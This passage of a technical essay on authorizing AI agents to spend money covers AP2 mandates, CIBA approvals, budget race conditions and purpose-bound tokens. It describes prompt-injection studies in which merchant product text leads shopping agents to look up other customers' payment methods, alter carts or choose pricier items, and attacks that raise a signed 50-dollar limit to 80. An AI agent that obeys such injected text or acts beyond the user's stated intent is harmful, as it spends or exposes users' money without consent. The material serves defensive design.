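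Choosing which actions should require a prompt is also hard. Forwarding an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it, so sending should require a prompt, as paying and deleting do, even though it seems routine. A service can fix the list of such actions in advance. If a model chooses instead, it will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier of its two articles, Anthropic reported that its classifier let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

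None of these experiments used passkeys; participants clicked or typed their approval. A fingerprint takes a little more effort, so it might make people pause, but it might equally become a reflex, as unlocking a phone has. Ganesan concedes that only user studies can show whether people read such prompts carefully. Previewing an action's effects more clearly might also help, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes testing whether showing those effects improves decisions or only makes people more confident in them.

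## What changes when the agent works while nobody is watching?

Ana can approve a payment only while she is awake. If her assistant finds at three in the morning that a supplier has cut the price of printer toner, it can't use her passkey, which requires her touch. A device-bound key that signs without any action from her would work at any hour, but any program that controls the agent runtime could also use it, even if the key is stored in secure hardware.

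An agent in unattended operation, with no person present to approve what it does, therefore needs either a way to reach Ana or authority that she gave earlier. Three designs provide one or the other:

| Design | What allows a payment at 3 a.m. | What hostile software on the laptop can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored refresh token | A consent screen Ana clicked through, perhaps months ago | Anything within the token's scopes |
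| Request to her phone | Her answer at that moment | Send her requests, and misuse any token she approves |
| Limits signed in advance | A mandate she signed earlier | Spend whatever the limits still allow |

### Stored refresh tokens

A stored refresh token is the easiest option to set up because the service needs no new features, but Ana isn't there to notice a strange payment while the agent works.

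Rotating refresh tokens exposes a thief sooner when the agent works all night than when the laptop is closed, because the agent's real runtime also keeps renewing its token. Rotation still doesn't stop hostile software on Ana's own machine.

### Asking a phone, and treating silence as refusal

The OpenID Foundation's standard for Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a program ask for a user's approval on another device:

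1. The runtime logs in to the bank's authorization server with its own credentials, identifies Ana and states the permission it wants.
2. The server returns a request number and an expiry time, and sends a prompt to Ana's phone.
3. Ana approves or refuses.
4. The runtime asks for the result at intervals, or the server notifies it. If Ana approved, the runtime gets an access token.

If the request expires, the runtime gets an error and no token, so silence counts as refusal. The agent's developer can still undo this protection by mistake by having the runtime fall back on a broad stored token after a timeout, which lets the agent act without Ana's approval.

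The request can include a short message for her screen and structured permissions with the amount and the payee. CIBA leaves the method of approval to the authorization server, which may accept a tap or require a passkey signature.

If the agent asks Ana to approve a purchase at 3 a.m. and the request expires after five minutes, it will almost certainly fail. Keeping the request open until 8 a.m. lets her decide over breakfast, and most purchases can wait that long. The longer window is fairly safe if the request fixes the amount and the payee, though the service should check the price again before it acts.

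A misled agent, or an attacker with its credentials, could also send approval prompts all night until Ana approves one to make them stop. CIBA lets the server require Ana's secret code before it prompts her phone. But the runtime has to send that code, so an unattended agent would need a stored copy, and an attacker who controlled the runtime would have it too. A cap on prompts per night is more useful here.

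### The parties in an AP2 purchase

With signed limits, Ana can give her approval in the evening and the assistant can act on it at night. Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol that Google created, supports this. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

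AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and carries out the purchase. Here it is Ana's assistant.
- The trusted surface is a screen that shows Ana the terms and obtains her consent. No language model may run it.
- The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, keeps her payment details and releases a payment credential for a particular purchase.
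- The merchant sells the goods and signs a statement of what is in the cart and what it costs.
- The merchant payment processor handles the payment for the merchant.

The card network and the bank that issued the card stand behind these five. One company may play several or all of the roles.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary program code must do all the checking, even where a merchant or wallet uses a language model to communicate. The protocol started with cards and similar methods, and real-time bank transfers are on its roadmap, so the examples below assume Ana's suppliers take cards.

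### From the open mandate to the receipt

AP2 divides a purchase into a checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and a payment mandate, which covers the money. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits for purchases the agent has yet to choose, and a closed mandate covers one finished cart. Suppose Ana lets her assistant buy office supplies from three suppliers:

1. The assistant drafts the open mandates from what she asked for.
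2. The trusted surface shows her the drafts. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the surface signs them with her key.
3. Ana goes to bed. At three the assistant fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout listing the goods and the price.
4. The runtime writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate and signs both with the agent's key. Each contains a hash of the merchant's signed checkout and a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
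5. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, checks them and releases a payment credential.
6. The merchant receives that credential along with the open and closed checkout mandates, checks the mandates and starts the payment.

Simplified, Ana's open payment mandate could look like this:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    {"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 30000},
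    {"type": "payment.budget", "currency": "EUR", "max": 1000.00},
    {"type": "payment.agent_recurrence", "frequency": "ON_DEMAND"},
    {"type": "payment.allowed_payees",
     "allowed": ["Toner shop", "Paper shop", "Courier"]},
    {"type": "payment.reference",
     "conditional_transaction_id": "hash-of-open-checkout-mandate"}
  ],
  "cnf": {"jwk": "public-key-of-Ana's-agent"},
  "iat": 1796115600,
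  "exp": 1798761600
}
```

The `cnf` entry contains the agent's public key. A thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching private key, because every closed mandate needs the agent's signature.

AP2's per-payment maximum is in whole cents, so Ana's 30000 means 300 euros. But AP2's sample value for that field is 100.50, and its sample budget is written as 1000.00. A wallet that read Ana's 30000 as euros would allow payments up to a hundred times larger than she meant.

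The budget also caps the agent's total spending under the mandate and does not reset each month. Ana gets a monthly limit by having the mandate expire at the end of the month, as this one does.

Each verifier checks a different part:

| Verifier | What it checks | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Credential provider, and the card network where it takes part | The chain of signatures, and whether the payment fits Ana's payment limits | A payment credential, or a receipt with an error |
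| Merchant | The chain of signatures, whether the hash matches the checkout it signed, and whether the goods fit Ana's checkout limits | A signed checkout receipt |
| Merchant payment processor | Whether the payment credential belongs to this checkout | A signed payment receipt |

Each receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate it corresponds to, which lets the parties reconstruct the purchase in a dispute. If a verifier doesn't recognize a limit, it must treat that limit as failed. It can then send the purchase back for Ana's direct approval, so a purchase attempted at 3 a.m. waits until she can approve it.

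Merchants don't have to see all her limits. The signed mandate can contain hashes in place of some entries, and the runtime reveals only the entries a verifier needs. The toner shop can see that it is on the list of allowed merchants, but it can't see the paper shop or the courier.

The checkout limits can also list acceptable goods, such as one box of toner from either of two brands. AP2 checks the list against one whole cart, so the assistant can't buy half the list tonight and the rest tomorrow. AP2 defers support for split orders because sharing a list across several orders makes duplicates harder to prevent.

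Either Ana or the company that supplies her agent can sign an open mandate. Ana signs with her own key if her wallet holds a credential that an outside issuer vouches for. The company can instead show her the limits on its own screen and sign with its own key. Merchants and wallets then have no signature from Ana and rely on the company's assurance that she agreed. AP2 requires the company to prevent the agent from accessing this key.

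### Verifiable Intent and the FIDO Alliance

Mastercard developed a related framework, Verifiable Intent, with Google. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 standardizes how the parties define and communicate a user's consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes the evidence for it. A bank could use that evidence to check what Ana approved without relying on the private logs of the company that runs her agent. Verifiable Intent works with AP2 but doesn't depend on it.

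Its limits look much like AP2's. A separate IETF draft proposes additional kinds of limit. One group covers what the agent may buy, such as merchants and goods, and another covers how it may pay.

The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced on 28 April that Google was contributing AP2 and Mastercard was contributing Verifiable Intent. The alliance's Payments Technical Working Group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is using both as a starting point for specifications for purchases that agents initiate. A new Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, covers how users delegate any kind of action to agents.

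As far as public reports show, neither group announced a finished standard in the following months. In September, Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve* described the alliance's work as continuing and the Google, Mastercard and Visa protocols as still in development. AP2 v0.2 is published, but the working group may still change it.

### A monthly limit with 820 euros spent

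By mid-month the assistant has spent 820 of Ana's 1,000 euros, and it proposes four more payments:

| Payment | At most 300 euros? | Allowed payee? | Month's total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 euros to the toner shop | No | Yes | 1,130 | Refused |
| 290 euros to the toner shop | Yes | Yes | 1,110 | Refused |
| 150 euros to a stranger | Yes | No | 970 | Refused |
| 150 euros to the paper shop | Yes | Yes | 970 | Accepted |

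A verifier can apply the limits on amount and payee using only the two mandates. The signed text doesn't include the 820 euros, because Ana signed the open mandate before the assistant had spent anything, and updating it would break her signature. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a similar case, where a fourth purchase of 70 dollars takes the total past a monthly limit although the payment credential is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong.

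A verifier therefore needs a record of earlier payments. The limit can still fail if several services keep separate records. Suppose the assistant can pay through two wallets, and at 3 a.m. both have recorded 820 euros of spending. It orders toner for 150 euros through one and paper for 150 through the other at the same moment. Each wallet adds 150 to 820, gets 970 and accepts. The total is now 1,120 euros, over the 1,000-euro limit, though every signature is valid and each wallet added correctly. With ten wallets holding the same outdated total, the assistant could spend 1,800 euros when only 180 remained.

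The same thing can happen inside one company when its servers read a balance before any of them has updated it. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) notes that two simultaneous requests can defeat an ordinary limit this way, with or without an AI agent.

### Reserving the money first

The remedy is to set the money aside before paying. *Provable Authority*, which describes a product of the authors' company, ChainIT, does this before it issues a single-use permission to pay. For Ana's budget, one record would hold both what the assistant has spent and what it has reserved, and a payment could go ahead only if

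spent + reserved + new payment ≤ 1,000.

The check and the reservation have to be a single step that no other request can interrupt. If the toner order arrives first, 150 euros are reserved for it. The paper order would then bring the total to 820 + 150 + 150 = 1,120 euros, so it is refused.

If the connection to the toner shop drops after the order goes out, the runtime can't tell whether the shop took the money. If it did, releasing the reservation would let the assistant spend the same 150 euros twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the amount charged to the budget until the outcome is known. It also gives each operation a fixed identifier, so that a retry reuses the existing reservation. While the outcome is unknown, Ana may be unable to use 150 euros that the shop never collected.

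An agent that hands work to other agents has the same problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* cites earlier research that documented 63 budget overruns in production systems. Signed tokens alone don't prevent these overruns. In *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, a token's budget is a ceiling for that token, and the program that checks the token doesn't add up spending. An assistant with 180 euros left could therefore give each of two helpers a token for 180 euros.

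*Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, instead subtracts a helper's allowance from its parent's. If the helper gets 100 euros, the assistant has 80 left. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by giving a helper a negative one. That version also let agents continue after their dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults.

Replacing a mandate can also reset the agent's spending total. Customers of the payment company Dakota could once change a limit only by cancelling the mandate and creating another, which gave the agent a fresh budget. Dakota now adds a new version to the existing mandate and carries the spending over. If an agent has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 limit and the customer raises the limit to 20,000, the agent can spend another 11,000, not the 20,000 the old design would have allowed.

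### Who keeps the record

AP2's budget rule requires the verifier to add up all earlier payments under the mandate, but AP2 doesn't define a common record that Ana's two wallets would share. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for card payments, addressed this gap on 1 September in a draft framework that proposes "Intent Services", a shared layer where participants can register a customer's instructions, look them up and track their state. EMVCo names cumulative budgets and recurring purchases as cases that may need it. The draft was open for public comment until 30 September, and EMVCo presents it as a basis for possible specifications.

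Card companies could also keep the record themselves. In October, American Express published a framework that gives the card issuer the customer's approved limits before the agent buys anything. The agent exchanges proof of the customer's approval for a payment credential, and later steps check the purchase against what the customer approved. An issuer that sees every charge on a card can keep a reliable total for that card, but it wouldn't see what the assistant spends through Ana's other accounts. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the framework had no live integrations at the time.

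### AP2's rule against double spending

A misled shopping agent could use one open mandate to approve several purchases. To prevent this, AP2 mainly relies on a rule that the agent must not present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the verifier rejected the previous attempt. The rule works only if the agent follows it, and AP2 counts the agent as a possible attacker.

Under AP2's advice to developers, ordinary code separate from the model can hold the agent's key and check each closed mandate before signing it. The runtime also has to keep the receipts where the model can't alter them. If that code works, a hostile email that misleads the model won't lead to a second signature. Hostile software that takes over the whole runtime can still skip the check and use the key.

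Wallets, card networks and payment processors are better placed to enforce the rule, but AP2 permits them to reject overlapping mandates without requiring it. Read literally, the rule also conflicts with AP2's own recurring payments. It would stop the assistant from making a second payment after a successful first one, because success produces no rejection receipt. To support Ana's monthly mandate, a wallet has to rely on the running total instead.

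### The replay study

AP2's first version left more of this unresolved. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when somebody resubmits a valid mandate or redirects it to another merchant. A thief might find the mandate in a log, but an ordinary retry after a network error can also submit it twice.

The team, all at eBay, built a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times, which is how they read AP2's requirements then. They compared it with one that made two further checks. One compares a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted operation with a hash inside the signed mandate. The other records a one-time number from each mandate and refuses it the second time. The team then ran simulated attacks with each check alone and with both:

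| Verifier | Same mandate sent again | Mandate redirected elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | Accepted | Accepted |
| With the context hash | Accepted | Refused |
| With the one-time number | Refused | Accepted |
| With both | Refused | Refused |

The basic verifier stopped 0% of the attacks and the full one stopped 100%, with no legitimate requests refused. These figures are not very surprising, because a program that never checks for repeats will accept every repeat, and one that keeps a perfect list will refuse them all. The study's more useful finding is that neither check can replace the other.

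It also suggests that the checks need little time or memory. With them, the average request took about 3.7 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second, including 2.5 milliseconds to verify the signature. The list of used numbers needed about 12 megabytes, but each test of it lasted only ten seconds, so it never held more than about 100,000 entries. With the proposed 60-second window, it would hold 600,000 and take roughly 72 megabytes, which is still small.

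The 60-second window matters more when the agent works unattended. The team's verifier rejects any mandate older than that, so it can delete each one-time number after a minute. This suits a closed mandate, which the agent signs just before paying. But Ana's open mandate lasts a month, so the record of her spending must last as long. The one-time numbers don't protect her budget either, because an agent that signs two different closed mandates gives each its own number.

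Version 0.2 requires much of what the context hash provided. A closed payment mandate must name its payee, identify its open mandate, and contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. Merchants must confirm that the hash belongs to the latest checkout, so a thief can't attach Ana's approval to another cart. Verifiers still don't have to enforce single use, but the hash helps a merchant that wants to, since a second copy of the mandate points to an order the merchant has already filled.

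Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier can't stop a manipulated agent from using a valid mandate for a purpose its owner never intended. In that case, Ana's limits would cap the losses but not prevent the misuse.

### What unattended work requires

An agent that works overnight needs all the protections that a supervised one needs, and Ana also has to do some of the supervising before she goes to bed.

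She has to set the limits beforehand in terms a program can check, such as "300 euros" and a list of payees. American Express warns that its protection against agents' mistakes may not cover subjective instructions such as "best" or "really nice". She should also read the limits on a screen the agent doesn't control, because under AP2 the agent drafts them.

The service that pays, or a broker between it and the agent, has to enforce the limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that the surrounding system set an agent's limits when a session starts and track them itself, and that a helper's limits can never exceed those of the agent that created it. One of these limits caps the number of irreversible effects rather than an amount of money, so Ana could allow her assistant to stop any number of idle servers overnight but delete none.

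Limiting the total of an agent's actions requires a record that every verifier consults, and this is the least developed part. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorization for agents and named limits on combined actions and enforcement at the moment the agent acts as the two main gaps that nobody had closed.

Mandates should also expire soon. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample open mandates last an hour. Ana's monthly mandate is convenient but leaves the whole remaining budget exposed for weeks. She could instead sign a 100-euro mandate each evening that expires at eight, but people who confirm the same thing every night may stop reading it. The nightly mandates would also need a shared limit, or together they could allow about 3,000 euros a month.

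Ana needs a way to pause the agent without relying on it. AP2 advises the shopping agent to offer controls for active mandates, but controls on a separate trusted surface are outside its scope. If Ana suspects hostile software on her laptop, she should trust a pause button in the assistant's own window least. A shared record could block new reservations as soon as she pressed pause on her phone, whereas a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times would keep accepting payments.

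Alerts should come from the bank or wallet, because hostile software can suppress the assistant's own messages. AP2 recommends notifying users even when the agent acts alone. Notices of small successful payments can wait for a morning summary. A run of refused payments should trigger an audible alert, even at 3 a.m., because it may mean that something is pushing the agent to exceed its limits. If Ana sleeps through it, she can lose at most the 180 euros left in this budget before she wakes, provided both wallets check the same record.

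## Can a correctly signed action still be the wrong one?

Ana's signed limits cap what she can lose overnight, but they don't record which purchase she wanted. Suppose she asks for a 60-euro toner cartridge and the assistant orders a 95-euro one from a shop on her list. The amount is under her maximum, the payee is allowed and the payment is signed with the agent's key, so it passes the wallet's checks.

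### "Transfer" and "100 dollars to Bob"

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between permission and intention with a user who wants to send 100 dollars to Bob. The bank can't tell from a transfer scope how much the user wants to send, to whom, or how many times.

Narrower permissions prevent only some wrong actions. An agent with permission to pay up to 500 dollars can still pay 499 when the user said 100. Rich Authorization Requests can fix the amount and the payee, but only if both are known when the user approves. If the task is "pay a quarter of my credit-card balance", the agent must first look up the balance at another bank. The user would have to approve the payment after that, and a task with many steps would bring back the stream of prompts that people approve without reading.

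AP2's mandates include signed limits on amount and payee, but a purchase that meets them can still differ from what the user intended. The shopping agent drafts the limits before the user signs, and AP2 doesn't specify how the agent works out what the user wants. After the user signs, the agent also chooses among all the purchases within the limits.

### A 50-dollar limit that became 80

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) examines each stage of a purchase under version 0.2 of AP2, from setting up keys to keeping records, and lists 48 threats. It covers five kinds of deployment, including a marketplace that acts for many sellers and a tool server that the buyer's and seller's agents share.

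To rank the threats, the team averaged two scores out of ten, one for the severity of the flaw and one for how much the agent's autonomy, tools and unpredictability add to it. They multiplied the average by 0.97 because they had seen the attacks only in tests. Feeding misleading text to the agent before anyone signs scored 8.3 and 6.5, for a final score of 7.2. Scores of 7.0 and above count as high risk, and eight threats reached that level in at least one kind of deployment.

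One person assigned the scores, but eight outside raters who applied the same rules to a sample of 25 threats chose the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The total of 48 threats depends more on the method used to find them. A different kind of automated analysis found 32 of them, fully or in part. Two outside reviewers judged the other 16 valid and distinct, after settling one disagreement.

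No complete public deployment of AP2 existed, so the team built its own testbed and demonstrated five attacks that together cover the eight high-risk threats. One of them changes the limits before the user signs:

1. A user asks her agent to buy one camera for at most 50 dollars while she is away.
2. A helper model inside the agent compares the drafted limits with her request and should raise an alarm if they differ. A software update has loosened its instructions, so it now accepts differences that the context seems to justify.
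3. The merchant's terms claim that the purchase may need authorization for up to 80 dollars. Its price-quoting tool returns a range of 50 to 80 dollars and doesn't name a payee.
4. The agent's software copies these values into the open payment mandate, which now has a maximum of 80 dollars and no list of allowed payees.
5. The trusted surface presents the higher maximum and the missing payee list as room for checkout costs. The user has had no warning, so she signs.
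6. The merchant charges 80 dollars for the same camera, and every signature and limit check succeeds.

The attack fails if any of these links is missing, and the user could see the 80-dollar figure. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack is possible, not that it is likely. It also shows that the later checks can do little, because the wallet enforces the signed 80-dollar limit and has no record that she asked for 50.

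Aviv and colleagues propose remedies that take the decision away from the model. Fixed code compares the draft with the user's stated maximum. Text from the merchant may supply a price but may never raise the maximum or remove a restriction. The trusted surface shows the exact maximum in the draft, warns if the payee list is missing, and does not sign if that maximum exceeds the one the user stated.

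The other four demonstrations exploit gaps around the mandates:

- A competitor registers a tool under a name close to the real one, collects transaction details from the requests it receives, and uses them to call functions meant only for the credential provider.
- A credential provider that serves many merchants stores their approvals together without recording whose they are, so one merchant can retrieve a payment token belonging to another's customer.
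- An attacker who answers the agent's search for a merchant uses an address one character off, and the agent falls back to the older, weaker version of the protocol.
- A thief with a stolen card number runs a shopping agent that reports its own payment as low risk. The verifiers believe it and skip the extra identity check.

Each of these has a conventional fix, such as matching an address exactly or accepting risk data only from an authorized source that signs it. The team's scanner looks for such mistakes in a company's code. With all its checks on, it found between 50% and 100% of the threats tested, depending on the deployment. Aviv and colleagues caution that future deployments may not fail in the same ways as their testbed.

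### Product text that changes what the agent buys

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, assumed an honest user and an honest wallet. Their attacker is a merchant that can write whatever it likes in its own product descriptions. They ran AP2's published sample software without changing it, on the Gemini Flash-Lite models that its sample agents specify or will move to, and tested three attacks:

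| What the product text changes | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whose payment details the agent looks up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the documented default | 90% of 50 trials |
| What goes into the signed cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 trials |
| Which of the displayed products the agent picks | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the default's successor | 73.3% of 90 trials |

The texts in the lookup and cart attacks contain instructions. The lookup attack gets the agent to ask the wallet for another customer's payment methods, and the cart attack gets it to add an item, change a price or send the money to a different seller. The text in the choice attack contains only a factual claim, for instance about stock, that gives the agent a reason to prefer the more expensive of two products. The agent then buys a product that the shop displayed, at the displayed price.

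The choice attack succeeded only 23.3% of the time on the documented default model, so developers who move to its successor would make their agents easier to steer. It worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates between 23.3% and 73.3%, and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 41.1%. It worked only 1.2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which tended to check availability with the merchant, suggest something else or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore learn to verify a seller's claims, but a buyer cannot tell from the vendor or the price whether it does. In a separate test, the lookup attack succeeded in 5% of trials on one Google model and 95% on another.

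The success rates for the lookup and cart attacks apply to a persistent attacker. The team reworded the attack texts over three rounds against an undefended agent, and success rose from 32% to 90% for the lookup attack and from 14% to 56% for the cart attack. An ordinary merchant's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

The team also tried the choice attack on Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing the same kind of claim, its recommendation changed in seven to twelve of twelve trials, depending on the wording. The recommendation never changed when the page lacked the claim. The samples are small, but the difference is large. Shopping agents normally get product text by fetching it.

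### What the A-VIP defence blocks and what it can only flag

Louck and colleagues built A-VIP, a defence for AP2 that checks whether the agent's actions stay within the user's signed request, mostly without analysing what the merchant's text means.

To stop the lookup attack, A-VIP removes the agent's ability to name a customer. The agent sends only its session number, and the wallet's side works out which user is signed in. The agent gets back a single-use token that works only for one cart and one merchant. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that a simple wallet rule against looking up other people's accounts would also stop the leak. Their token adds protection against reuse elsewhere, and they checked its rules with a program that searches for violations.

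For the cart attack, A-VIP keeps a snapshot of the products and prices that the shop displayed. It refuses a cart if a line was not in the display, a price has changed, the quantity is more than the user asked for, or the total does not match the sum of the lines. The money must also go to the seller that displayed the product. In the tests, these checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart and refused no legitimate ones. They rely on an accurate snapshot, however. The agent's software records it, so hostile software that controls the runtime could falsify it.

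These checks don't catch the choice attack. The team ran them on 68 carts that the attack had produced, and all 68 passed because each contained a displayed product at its displayed price. A-VIP therefore prompts the user to confirm the extra spending if she has not set a budget and the agent picks a product more expensive than the cheapest one that meets her requirements.

This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted legitimate purchases. Of 24 requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it triggered a question for all 16 that had no stated budget and for none of the eight that had one.

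Louck and colleagues recommend stating a budget to avoid the extra prompts. But if Ana sets a budget of 100 euros, the rule treats any price up to that amount as approved, so a merchant could steer her from the 60-euro cartridge to the 95-euro one without triggering a prompt. The rule also misses a promoted product that costs no more than the alternative. When the rule does trigger a prompt, the protection depends on Ana's answer, and in Yan's experiment people approved 40% of the unrequested actions when asked about every one.

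A-VIP also scans product text for suspicious instructions, but the scan is weak. It wrongly flagged 12% of honest texts in a stress test, and attackers who could see its verdicts and try again got 79% of their cart instructions past it.

### PAuth: each service works out which call to expect

The A-VIP checks compare the cart with what the shop displayed. In PAuth, a system by Sharma and colleagues, each service itself compares the requests it receives with the user's own words. In their main example, a user with a Citi credit card and a Chase account asks to have a quarter of the Citi balance paid from Chase if that balance is over 1,000 dollars.

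1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks. The agent cannot change the text without breaking the signature.
2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the call that this bank should expect, which Sharma and colleagues call a slice.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in an envelope, a signed record that pairs the value with a description of how Citi produced it.
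4. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars to Citi and attaches the envelope.
5. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and gets 300. The amount and the payee match, so it pays.
6. If the agent asks for 301 dollars, or for 300 dollars to John, Chase shows the user that exact request and asks whether she wants it.

Simplified, Chase's slice looks like this:

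```
balance = Citi.getBalance(my Citi account)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from my Chase account, to my Citi account, balance / 4)
```

The language model runs once per task, when the task arrives. Fixed code makes every later decision, so a hostile email that the agent reads halfway through cannot change what Chase expects. The user doesn't have to approve the 300 dollars, which she never mentioned.

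Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks involving banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that a misled agent might make, by changing an amount or recipient, using a tool the task did not need, or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 normal tasks and stopped to ask the user about all 634 bad calls. The results were the same whether the tools ran inside one program or on separate servers. Translating a task cost between 0.2 and 3.8 cents on average, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own translation.

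The perfect scores apply to tasks that the team had reworded so that no information was missing. In their original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. The team also wrote the bad calls itself, and no attacker adapted to the system. Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

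### What PAuth takes for granted

PAuth assumes that the task is unambiguous. Sharma and colleagues treat vague language as a separate problem, but ordinary requests are often vague. Ana might say "pay the supplier's invoice" when the amount and account number are in an email. PAuth marks those values as unpredictable, so no payment can match them and the bank asks her about the payment. To avoid this, the agent can look up the values first and submit a fuller task, with the added parts highlighted for Ana to confirm. If the email is forged and Ana confirms the details, she signs a task that contains the forger's account number.

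PAuth does better when the user gives a rule that software can apply. One test task asked for the cheapest item under 80 dollars. The bank uses the shop's signed product list to identify that item and checks the total, so a persuasive description cannot get the agent to buy a more expensive one. No program can apply a request for "a good printer" as a rule like this. PAuth also trusts each service to report its own data accurately, so a shop can still steer the sale by removing the cheap item from its list.

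For their security, Sharma and colleagues assume, among other things, that the user carefully reviews every task. PAuth requires less reviewing than a system that seeks approval for each call, since 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five. One sentence is also easier to read than five technical requests. But Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the plainly dangerous commands they were shown, and one wrong digit in a highlighted account number is harder to spot. When nobody is there to answer, any request outside the task has to wait.

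Every service runs a language model. The four models that the team tried wrote correct programs for every task they were tested on, though three were tested on only part of the set. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would nearly always cause an unnecessary question, because a wrong program is unlikely to match a wrong call by chance. That argument is weaker if the agent and the bank use the same model, because both could misread a sentence in the same way. The bank's program would then match the mistaken payment that the agent requests.

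The team also argues that nobody can inject instructions into the bank's model, because it has no access to outside data. But the model receives the definitions of the tools at every connected service. If these include free text, a hostile service could use it to try to influence the translation. The generated programs must follow a fixed grammar, which limits what such an attack could achieve but doesn't obviously prevent it.

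Running the model at the service also reduces privacy, because Chase has to read the whole task, including any parts that concern other companies. A website that doesn't adopt PAuth gets no protection from it unless an organization places a credential broker in front of the site. The broker is a trusted program that checks each call and holds the OAuth tokens, and security then depends on it.

### Tokens tied to a declared purpose

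Some designs record an action's purpose in its token. The IETF's *Txn-Tokens* (2026) is a draft standard for short-lived tokens that travel with one transaction through a company's systems. It treats the transaction's intent or purpose as a key part of the token's contents and advises defining it as narrowly as possible. The IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* adds an `act` field, as in token exchange, to identify the agent.

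Culea's one-minute tokens for agents on a user's own computer also work this way. The agent sends the intended tool call and a hash of its declared purpose to a token service, which checks both against policy before issuing the token.

The hash shows that nobody has changed the purpose since the agent declared it, but a service can't read a purpose from its hash. It must either hold the original text or decide on other grounds. Since the purpose comes from the agent and not from the user, the outcome also depends on what a misled agent would declare:

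| What the agent does | What it might declare | What has to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes a branch when the user asked for a pull request | The deletion, stated openly | An access token that covers only pull requests |
| Deletes the same branch | "Tidying up after the pull request" | The same access token, whatever the stated reason |
| Pays a forged invoice | "Paying the supplier's invoice" | A list of the supplier's accounts that the agent cannot edit |

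In the last case the agent has accepted the forged invoice as real, so it honestly declares the same purpose Ana would have written. Only a check that uses something other than what the agent reports about itself can stop the payment. The verifiers in Aviv and colleagues' stolen-card demonstration had no such source, because they took the risk report from the agent they were supposed to be checking.

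Investigators can still use a declared purpose to compare what an agent reported with what it did. It can also expose a careless attack in which the declared purpose plainly does not match the tool call.

Surapani and colleagues describe the problem as circular. If the model that needs permission also writes the policy that governs it, hostile text can expand the agent's authority through the authorization process. They suggest having the user approve or narrow a readable draft of the policy, preparing standard permissions for common tasks, or developing a formal theory for translating requests into permissions. None of these approaches offers guarantees yet.

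*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang (2026), restricts where an action's purpose can come from. A gateway outside the agent derives a short-lived certificate from the user's own message. Emails, attachments, web pages and the agent's earlier answers cannot add to the certificate, which can only narrow the permissions the organization has already set. The gateway then hides tools the request does not call for and checks the contents of each call. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, the gateway rejects a call to enter 2,350.

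Across 306 trials with real models, no unsafe action was completed. But the gateway still accepted some unsafe requests as drafts for later review, at rates between about 9% and 27%. Deriving the certificates more strictly removed these drafts but made the agent substantially less useful. Zhu and Wang conclude that the main remaining difficulty is making certificates precise enough, which is the same difficulty PAuth has with vague tasks.

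The IETF's *Txn Challenge* (2026), another draft, relies on a description of the operation instead of a statement of purpose. The agent's software takes this description to an authorization server, which obtains any approval needed and issues a token for that operation. This doesn't require anyone to believe the agent's reasons, but someone still has to judge whether the operation is the right one.

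### Are limits on the damage enough?

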